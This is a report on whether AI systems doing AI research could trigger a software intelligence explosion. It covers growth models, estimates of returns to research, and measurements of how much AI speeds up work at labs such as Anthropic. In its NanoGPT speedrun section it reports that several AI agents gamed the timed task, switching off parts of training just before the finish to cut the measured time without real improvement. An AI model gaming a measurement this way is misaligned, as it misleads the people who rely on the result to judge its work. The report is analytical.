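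Epoch AI now publishes its capabilities index by skill as well as overall. In September 2026, it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Fable scored higher in software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. Using the index to compare the two companies' software efficiency would require choosing a skill first and knowing each model's training compute.

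Separate indices still don't measure skills that no benchmark covers, so those skills in effect have a weight of zero. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described a trial in which staff gave six models real tasks from their jobs. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index.

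## From research effort to efficiency gains

To predict what will happen when AI systems do AI research, forecasters need to know how fast efficiency grows each year, how much research produced that growth, and how much more research the next improvement will take. They link research effort to efficiency gains with a growth model that economists first developed for technology in general.

### The growth equation

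The model goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Applied to AI, it reads

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, measured against a fixed reference method. R is the research effort at a given moment, including researchers' work and experiment compute. The constant a only sets the units.

The exponent λ describes crowding. Teams working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling the effort usually less than doubles the pace. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the same effort yields a smaller percentage gain as S rises. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses central values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. With these values, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and each tenfold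 gain in efficiency slows further progress by a factor of about 1.8 for the same effort.

Economists call this model semi-endogenous. Research inside the model drives growth, but growth stays steady only if research effort keeps rising. If effort is constant, S still grows, but more and more slowly.

The returns to software research, r, follow from the two exponents. Let g_S and g_R be the yearly growth rates of efficiency and effort in natural logarithms, so that tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. Rising effort speeds progress up by λ × g_R a year, and the rising difficulty slows it down by β × g_S. If efficiency grows steadily, the two effects cancel:

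λ × g_R = β × g_S, and therefore r = g_S ÷ g_R = λ ÷ β.

Efficiency then rises by a factor of 2^r each time effort doubles. The same holds for cumulative effort, because when it grows exponentially, it doubles as often as yearly effort.

If a developer doubles its research effort once and then stays at twice its old path, the equation implies that progress speeds up only temporarily. The extra gains use up easy ideas sooner, so growth drifts back to its former rate. Efficiency ends up 2^r times as high as it would have been without the doubling. If r is 1.2, that is a factor of 2.3, or about nine months of progress at threefold growth a year.

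### Calculating r

r is a ratio of two growth rates, so anyone with estimates of both can calculate it. Suppose research effort grows 2.5-fold a year. This figure is illustrative, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites 2- to 3-fold annual growth in staff numbers at leading AI companies.

| Efficiency growth a year | Growth credited to research | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.2 |
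| 10× | 10× | ln 10 ÷ ln 2.5 = 2.5 |
| 10×, two thirds of it (in logarithms) from larger training runs | 2.15× | ln 2.15 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.84 |

The last row excludes the growth that existing scale-dependent methods get from larger training runs. That growth would stop if the hardware stopped growing. The published growth rates therefore give values of r both above and below 1 in the table, depending on what caused the growth, which is an open question.

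Research effort is just as uncertain. If efficiency grew threefold a year, r would be 1.6 if effort doubled every year and 1.0 if it tripled. Headcount also leaves out the compute used for experiments. The stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so a measure of effort that included compute would rise faster than headcount and give a lower r.

### When AI systems supply the effort

The value of 1 matters because of what happens when AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. In the simplest case, doubling software efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort R then rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

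growth rate of S = a × S^(λ − β), with a new constant a.

If r is above 1, that is, if λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and if r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. In one version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs six papers from two researchers and takes three months, the third needs 18 papers from four researchers and takes 4.5 months, and progress continues to slow. In the other version, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and 1.1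 months, shrinking so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months.

Software efficiency can grow quickly for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson start from a doubling time of one month. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so all five give a roughly 30-fold gain in under a year. With r at 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

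No real quantity can become infinite after eight months, and the result partly reflects an assumption that each improvement takes effect at once. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In practice, developers may have to train a new model in each cycle, which can take months, though they could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For instance, a 30-fold gain could make a training run three times shorter and leave a factor of ten for a more capable model.

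The simple case also assumes that one doubling of efficiency is worth exactly one doubling of research effort. It could be worth more, because developers can use the gain to train smarter AI researchers instead of running more copies. It could be worth less if AI does only part of the work or if experiments hold it up. Let m be the number of doublings of research effort that come from one doubling of efficiency. Acceleration then requires

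r × m > 1.

This product is the strength of the feedback loop. Historical growth rates give an estimate of r, but m depends on what AI systems can contribute to research. Much of the disagreement between the forecasts below is about m.

### Forethought's estimates

Eth and Davidson estimated r in fields where Epoch AI had compared efficiency growth with the number of researchers. Their best data came from image classifiers, with a central estimate of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson raised the range to about 1–4 to allow for post-training and better capabilities, then lowered it to about 0.5–2 for a world with fixed hardware.

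Davidson and Houlden, in the later of the two Forethought studies, began with the same 1.4 and adjusted it step by step.

| Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also make AI researchers more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains (× 1.45) | About 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | About 3 |
| Researchers have no new hardware scales to explore (× 9/16) | About 1.7 |
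| Returns have fallen further by 2030 (− 0.5) | About 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row is an estimate of m, so the final 1.2 already measures the strength of the whole loop. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for it, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

The factor of 9/16 comes from comparing two studies of image classifiers, which found doubling times of 9 and 16 months. That is thin evidence, but Forethought's later doubling times for the LSTM and Transformer experiments, 13 months at constant compute and 7 months with growing training runs, give nearly the same factor.

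The cut from 4 to 3 is more doubtful. Davidson and Houlden's own equation splits research effort into labour and experiment compute:

R = labour^α × compute^(1 − α), with α = 0.5.

If labour and compute had grown equally fast in the past, freezing compute would halve r instead of lowering it by a quarter. The forecast uses the smaller cut because the largest experiments had grown along with the supply of compute, so researchers could not run more of them than before. Halving r and leaving the other steps unchanged would give a final value of about 0.6, and the median forecast would then be that progress fades.

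#### The initial jump

Davidson and Houlden's headline results depend less on this threshold than one might expect. Their simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much labour. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, where the exponent 0.3 is the product of λ and α. Faster thinking does not make researchers get in each other's way more, so the 30-fold speed contributes a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Multiplying the two factors gives a 15-fold speed-up. Survey answers from five AI researchers convert to average speed-ups of 10 and 28 times, depending on how the interviewers put the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

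They then simulated progress with compute held constant:

- The chance of at least three years' worth of recent AI progress within one year is 57%.
- The chance of at least ten years' worth within one year is 18%.

Davidson and Houlden assume that compute and software each supplied half of recent progress, so software has to advance six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one. The median initial jump of 8 is enough for that even if progress never accelerates afterwards. Acceleration is slow at a loop strength of 1.2. Software would have to double about 20 times before its pace doubled, and returns would fall below 1 before then. The 57% estimate therefore depends mainly on the sudden addition of a great deal of labour. Reaching ten years of progress in one depends much more on strong returns and on software being far from its limits.

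### How far software efficiency can rise

Software efficiency has a limit, since no software can give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert. This means r must eventually fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden assume it falls by an equal amount with every doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero at the limit. They place this limit 6 to 16 powers of ten above the efficiency of the first AI that can do all AI research.

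Davidson and Houlden reach their estimate in two stages. They first compare AI training with human learning. A person's learning over a lifetime takes roughly 10^24 FLOP, by a common estimate. If the first such AI takes 10^28 FLOP to train, it learns one ten-thousandth as efficiently as a human, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden use a range of two to six. They then estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible method.

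| Source of improvement over human learning | Assumed gain |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10× to 100,000× |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3× to 10× |
| Better data | 3× to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3× to 10× |
| Better learning algorithms | 3× to 30× |
| Better coordination between minds | 3× to 10× |

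Multiplied together, these give about 4 to 14 powers of ten. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. The first row assumes that the rule of training language models on 20 tokens per parameter also applies to the connections in a brain. The other rows are mostly guesses. The gains would also be far larger than any on record. In the data Davidson and Houlden use, the largest clear example is a hundredfold gain in three years at the level of GPT-2.

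The distance to the limit matters even while the limit is far away. Starting from a loop strength of 1.2 and a median distance of 11 powers of ten, returns fall to 1 after a sixth of that distance, or just under two powers of ten. Progress then slows, though it may still be far faster than today. Returns could also stay high until close to the limit, or drop early because the remaining ideas need enormous experiments. Nobody has data that favours one of these paths.

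### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) builds the same feedback loop into a larger forecast. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing a rapid takeoff of AI capabilities. In the model, researchers, AI systems and experiment compute raise software efficiency. This increases effective compute, which makes AI systems better at research. The modellers extrapolate METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an AI needs to take over all of a company's coding.

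The model separates coding, which lets a team carry out experiments faster, from research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less once a team has to wait for experiment compute, but better taste gets more out of the same compute. AI Futures Project therefore expects any software-driven acceleration to come mainly from taste.

The modellers combine three estimates to test whether taste alone could sustain acceleration: how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's, how quickly taste improves with effective compute, and how fast ideas get harder to find. With median values, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the one before, so progress fades. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. These results leave out further gains from coding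 and extra compute, which the full model includes.

The earlier model behind *AI 2027* shows why β matters. It mistakenly treated a permanent doubling of research effort as a permanent doubling of the growth rate of software efficiency, with no β to bring growth back down. Correcting this and lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems help made the forecast date of the first superhuman coder about two years later. Adding experiment compute as a separate input made it about one year later still.

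The estimate of research taste is the weakest part of the model. The modellers base it on how quickly AI systems have passed through the range of human ability on other tasks, but choosing a promising experiment may not be like those tasks. They also assume that data improve as quickly as algorithms.

### Can labour replace experiment compute?

AI could soon multiply research labour far faster than anyone can build data centres. The benefit depends on how easily labour can take the place of experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labour rises 900-fold, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, while experiment compute stays the same. If labour and compute have equal weight, total research effort rises as follows:

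| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (labour is a poor replacement) | 2× |
| 1 (Davidson and Houlden's assumption) | 30× |
| 2 (labour is a good replacement) | 240× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite labour could only double research effort, while with an elasticity of 1 there is no ceiling. Small differences in elasticity therefore matter more than most of the other uncertainties in these models.

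The first argument for substitution is that efficiency gains reduce the compute each experiment takes, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. Eth and Davidson add that abundant AI researchers could find bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and analyse every result in depth. These researchers could also concentrate on prompting and other post-training techniques that need few large experiments, or rely on small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

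The main reason to doubt that small experiments are enough is that the gains from some innovations depend on scale, so small trials can rank methods in the wrong order for large runs. If decisive experiments must always be close to the size of the largest training run, greater efficiency does not let a team with fixed hardware run more of them.

Researchers' estimates suggest that compute is a moderate constraint. Those interviewed for *AI 2027* expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In a formula with constant exponents, this implies an exponent of about 0.22 for compute, well below Davidson and Houlden's 0.5. But the question was about a tenfold cut, and the answers may not apply when there is hundreds of times as much labour per unit of compute.

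Spending shares, however, suggest a lower α. If a company divides its budget well, the share it spends on an input equals that input's exponent, because otherwise moving money from one input to another would speed up research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing a model goes to researchers' pay. With Davidson and Houlden's other central values, an α of one third lowers the strength of the loop from 1.2 to 0.8.

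In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly by using changes in the relative price of labour and compute to see how readily AI companies substitute one for the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, a thousandfold increase in compute may have let researchers run hardly any extra experiments, and a statistical comparison based on raw compute will misjudge compute's importance.

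Randomly assigning labour and compute to teams would provide a better answer, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test that varies AI labour instead of human labour. They also propose asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until someone runs such a test, estimates of the elasticity will rest on judgement.

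### Two assessments from 2026

#### Cunningham and colleagues

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated the strength of the loop from published estimates. They multiplied three numbers:

- They set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort each grew about threefold a year (ln 3 ÷ ln 3).
- From the relationship between compute and Epoch AI's capabilities index, they estimated that tenfold effective compute adds about 15 points. That is 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm.
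- They estimated from reports by engineers that each extra index point had raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

The product is 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.59, so doubling efficiency raises research effort by a factor of about 1.5. For the loop to sustain itself, research effort would also have to double, which would require each index point to raise productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is currently too weak but appears to be getting stronger.

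That conclusion depends on the threefold growth rate, which comes from the 2024 study of pre-training. Other published rates for software efficiency change the result:

| Efficiency growth a year | r, if effort triples | Productivity gain needed per point | Strength of the loop at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15× (10× without two thirds from larger runs) | 0.7 | 22% | 0.41 |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% | 0.59 |
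| 6× | 1.6 | 9% | 0.95 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The loop is almost strong enough to sustain itself at the sixfold rate from the capabilities index, and already strong enough at Anson Ho's guess of tenfold. The finding that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is therefore less certain than the calculation suggests.

The estimate of 0.59 may also be too high. The 9% comes from what engineers report about their own work, but the equation requires the effect on all research effort, including the part that depends on experiment compute. If labour accounts for only half of that effort, the 9% falls to about 4.5% and the strength of the loop to 0.29. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they did not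 know how much of total spending it represented and thought the share was still small.

#### Naam

In the same month, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated a much larger shortfall on the blog Noahpinion. He wrote that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, as in the calculation above, the loop's present strength is roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only 7% to 15%.

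One can test this claim against the recent rise in capabilities. Epoch AI's index rose from 150 points for GPT-5 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra. With r at 1, these 16 points would have raised research effort by 27% to 60% under Naam's range, and almost fourfold at the other calculation's 9% per point. Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them mostly lie between 1.4 and 2 times, though a report from Anthropic gives about 4.

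Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity over those 16 points. If total research effort also doubled, the strength of the loop is 0.28, and it would have to be 3.5 times stronger. If labour is half of research effort and experiment compute is the rest, effort rose by a factor of 1.4, and the loop would have to be seven times stronger, which is within Naam's range. His figure is therefore plausible if r is close to 1 and experiment compute is a serious bottleneck. With tenfold efficiency growth and the same assumptions, the loop would have to be only about three times stronger.

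Naam also points to OpenAI's records of how its models performed on real research tasks. The models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% at around 15 minutes, whereas Claude Mythos Preview's fell to 80% at three hours on METR's coding tasks. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. The records are good evidence that AI could not yet run a research programme alone, but weak evidence of how strong the loop is, because an assistant that often needs help can still save a researcher a lot of time.

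In his follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that more copies of a model solve many problems faster but add little when a problem is too hard for one copy, and that the gains may even level off. If so, crowding makes λ lower for AI researchers than for people. With Davidson and Houlden's other central values, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.5 is enough to reduce the strength of the loop from 1.2 to 1.0. However, research consists of many separate problems, and thousands of agents can work on different ones. Developers can also use efficiency gains to make each agent more capable instead of adding copies.

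Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are sceptical of an intelligence explosion for a different reason. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out. Ideas also get harder to find in Forethought's model (β is above zero), but progress still accelerates if AI researchers multiply or improve quickly enough to compensate.

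### Partial and wider loops

A loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each part uses half of the compute. If AI nearly eliminates the compute one part needs, total compute falls by almost half and efficiency almost doubles, but efficiency cannot rise much further until someone improves the other part. Similarly, AI may get much better at tasks that a computer can check, including many that matter for AI research, without improving as quickly at other economically useful work. Software efficiency would then accelerate on coding and mathematics benchmarks, with much less effect on the wider economy.

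Assuming fixed hardware simplifies the mathematics, but developers are adding chips quickly. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more compute, and AI may eventually help to design and manufacture better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that these slower loops could produce acceleration even if the software loop is too weak alone. A value of r below 1 therefore rules out sustained acceleration from software alone only if each doubling of efficiency adds no more than one doubling of research effort. Even then, progress could accelerate once chips and investment respond as well.

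## Measuring how much AI speeds up the research

Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself depends on how much AI contributes to AI research. Researchers have tried to measure this by questioning staff at AI companies, counting lines of code, setting AI agents a fixed training task and examining a company's internal records. Their results range from almost no effect to a twelvefold gain, largely because they measured different things.

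### The progress multiplier

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the studies behind *AI 2027*, defines the AI R&D progress multiplier as how many times faster software improves with AI help than without it. It compares two imagined versions of the leading AI project. One can use AI freely, while the other can't use any AI system from after 2024 to improve its algorithms. Neither can increase its training compute by much. If the restricted project needs five weeks to make the progress the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5. No company runs the restricted project, so every figure for the multiplier is an estimate.

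The multiplier applies to time, so it acts as an exponent on the yearly growth factor. If software efficiency triples each year without AI, a multiplier of 2 gives two triplings a year. Efficiency then grows ninefold a year, not sixfold.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put the multiplier at 5 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that codes as well as a company's best engineer but 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. They put it at 25 for an AI that matches the best human researchers under the same speed and cost conditions, and at 250 and 2,000 for two later stages.

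The superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers also wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding takes up a fraction f of a project's time and nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/100).

The overall speedup is 2.0 if coding makes up half of research time and 4.8 if it makes up 80%. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach 5 by counting more effects, the first being that a company can rearrange its projects once coding takes almost no time.

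A worker's own productivity gain is usually larger than the multiplier, and the multiplier is larger than the gain in overall AI progress. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives three reasons why an engineer's gain produces a smaller gain in overall AI progress: engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to software progress, and software is only part of AI progress, perhaps 60% or 80%.

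Suppose AI lets engineers code twice as fast and coding is half of research labour. The staff then get through their work 1.33 times as fast. If labour has an exponent of 0.5 in research effort, as in Forethought's forecast, software improves √1.33 ≈ 1.15 times as fast. If software accounts for 70% of AI progress, overall progress is only 1.1 times as fast.

### What researchers say about their own speed

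In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier for the model Claude Mythos 5. METR reviewed the polls and considered them very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), two of METR's reasons were that staff put little effort into their answers and that one person's productivity gain is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

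In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, citing its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also pointed to its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their speed. In a randomised trial from 2025 (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. The tools dated from early 2025, and the slowdown probably no longer applies, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust the Slack polls.

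With a labour exponent of 0.5, even a true twelvefold gain across all research labour would give a multiplier of only about 3.5 (√12) on the speed of software improvement.

The amount of code researchers produce is easier to measure than their productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that each line of code was as valuable as before and that the code was no more verbose, then tried several standard economic models.

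In a simple model of this kind, coding has weight s in a researcher's output and everything else has weight 1 − s, so eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s. The multiplier is 2 if s is one third and 2.8 if s is one half. But if AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and the multiplier for s = 1/3 falls to 1.6. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

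OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up for three months to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answer among 101 staff was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The headcount figure implies that 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without, so the agents make labour about 1.7 times as productive.

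The two halves of the answer also imply how much labour and compute matter. Let α be the exponent of labour in research effort and 1 − α that of compute. If both losses would hurt equally, then

0.6^α = 0.7^(1 − α), which gives α ≈ 0.41.

The exponent of 0.41 lies between the 0.5 in Forethought's forecast and the one third that spending shares suggest. It implies that the agents raise research effort by a factor of only 0.6^(−0.41), or about 1.2. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two hypothetical questions, and a team might cope with a loss for three months but not for a year. Some of the staff may also have imagined falling back on weaker agents instead of none. Still, people asked what they would give up for AI seem to value it much less than people asked only for a multiple.

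### A fixed training task

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, relies less on opinion because everyone works on the same problem and the results are timed. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standardised hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. The 82 documented steps add up to a 33-fold speed-up, an average of about 4% per step. Some of the gains come from code that runs faster on the chip, which the usual definition of software efficiency excludes.

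METR used the contest to compare what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets but less on larger ones, because they tend to find the cheap improvements quickly and then fall behind.

To price human work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, most of it spent on ideas that did not work. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500.

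METR calls this price very uncertain, and it is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate of $250,000 for all the human effort so far. A 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would cost nearly $900,000 at $2,500 each. The early gains may have been much cheaper, as one would expect if ideas get harder to find.

The AI agents started from record number 78, set in March 2026, and could spend up to $10,000 per run on compute and operating costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that most were small adjustments to settings. Several times, agents took shortcuts that reduced the measured time without improving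 the training, such as switching off parts of it just before the finish.

In Anthropic's own task, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. The best speedup rose from about 3× with older Claude models to 52× with newer ones. On a logarithmic scale, a 52× speedup is more than 250 times as large as a 1.5% speedup.

Most of that difference probably comes from the starting point. A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original code ran at less than a fiftieth of the speed it could have reached. An agent can get much of that gain by applying techniques that engineers already know. The speedrun agents started with code that volunteers had already made about 30 times faster, so they had to find improvements that the volunteers had missed in nearly two years of competition. Differences between the models also account for some of the gap. Opus 4.8 was the strongest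 Claude model in METR's test, and Anthropic has since released better ones.

A developer's own training code is more like the speedrun than like Anthropic's task, because specialists have been improving it for years. Rising scores on Anthropic's task therefore show that models have become much better engineers, but they are weak evidence of how fast a leading developer finds new improvements. The speedrun may instead understate AI's contribution, because METR let the agents work alone, while researchers at AI companies mostly direct agents and select from their results. METR expects a well-managed combination to do better than either people or agents alone, although in its earlier studies people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it. The obvious next test would be to give the same researchers similar problems with and without AI, but this is hard to organise.

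### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

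The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the information it could access. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each domain, the history of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on agents and about 15 interviews with key staff. No outside group had reported comparable access before.

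Readers see much less of the evidence than METR did, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most direct evidence on software efficiency. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that outsiders will find it harder to check METR's work.

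METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

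That interval does not include uncertainty about the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so with some reasonable choices the acceleration almost disappears. The result also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

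When the analysis included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also suspects that Anthropic's progress up to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and notes that the index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

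The index has accelerated before, when AI did far less of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Since a new kind of training can apparently produce an acceleration as large as the one METR found, the index alone cannot show that AI caused the latest acceleration.

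METR nevertheless guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Staff said that AI mainly assisted researchers instead of making important contributions by itself, which fits the weak results of the autonomous agents in the speedrun.

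METR is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It had Anthropic's compute figures for each type of training, though the public cannot check them. A calculation with public numbers supports this conclusion. If compute and software had each been growing fourfold a year, compute growth would have had to rise to about 48-fold a year to produce the acceleration alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year.

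### Converting the index into software progress

A capabilities index rises with compute as well as software, so when the index rises 1.9 times as fast, software is not necessarily improving 1.9 times as fast. If the growth of compute has not changed, software has to account for the whole acceleration, which means it must be improving more than 1.9 times as fast as before.

Assume that the index rises by a fixed number of points whenever effective compute grows tenfold. Assume also that training compute and software efficiency each grew fourfold a year before October 2025, and that compute still does. In natural logarithms, the calculation is:

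- Before: ln 4 from compute + ln 4 from software = 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77 a year.
- After: 1.9 × 2.77 = 5.27 a year.
- Software after: 5.27 − 1.39 = 3.88 a year.

Software efficiency would now have to grow about 48-fold a year, since e^3.88 is about 48. Its logarithmic growth rate would be 2.8 times the earlier rate (3.88 ÷ 1.39), so Anthropic would be making 2.8 years of its earlier software progress in one year.

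Other figures for the acceleration of the index give very different results under the same assumptions:

| Acceleration of the index | Where the figure comes from | Acceleration of software | Software growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | METR's lowest alternative | 1.2 | 5× |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1.8 | 12× |
| 1.5 | Lower end of the 95% interval | 2.0 | 16× |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 2.8 | 48× |
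| 2.8 | Upper end of the 95% interval | 4.6 | About 590× |

The result also depends on the old rate of software growth, which nobody knows well. The new rate would be 28× if software had been growing threefold a year instead of fourfold, and about 280× if it had been growing tenfold.

Growth of 48-fold a year is hard to believe as a rate of frontier progress. Among the estimates from published models, only the least reliable are that high, and they concern catch-up progress. The figure may be too high because developers now train more on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, so a tenfold increase in effective compute adds more points to the index than it used to. If it adds a quarter more points, effective compute has to grow only 1.5 times as fast as before (1.9 ÷ 1.25), and software would grow about 17-fold a year. That is still very fast, but it is much lower than the 48-fold estimate, which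 assumes a fixed link between the index and effective compute.

AI causes only part of the acceleration. At 2.8 times the old pace, software makes 1.8 extra years of progress in each calendar year. If AI causes 80% of that extra progress, or 1.44 years, the researchers would have made 1.36 years of progress without it. The multiplier is 2.8 ÷ 1.36, or about 2.1. If AI causes only half of the acceleration, the multiplier is about 1.5. Both values slightly underestimate the multiplier in *Takeoff Forecast*, because Anthropic's researchers were already getting some help from AI before October 2025.

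### OpenAI's agents

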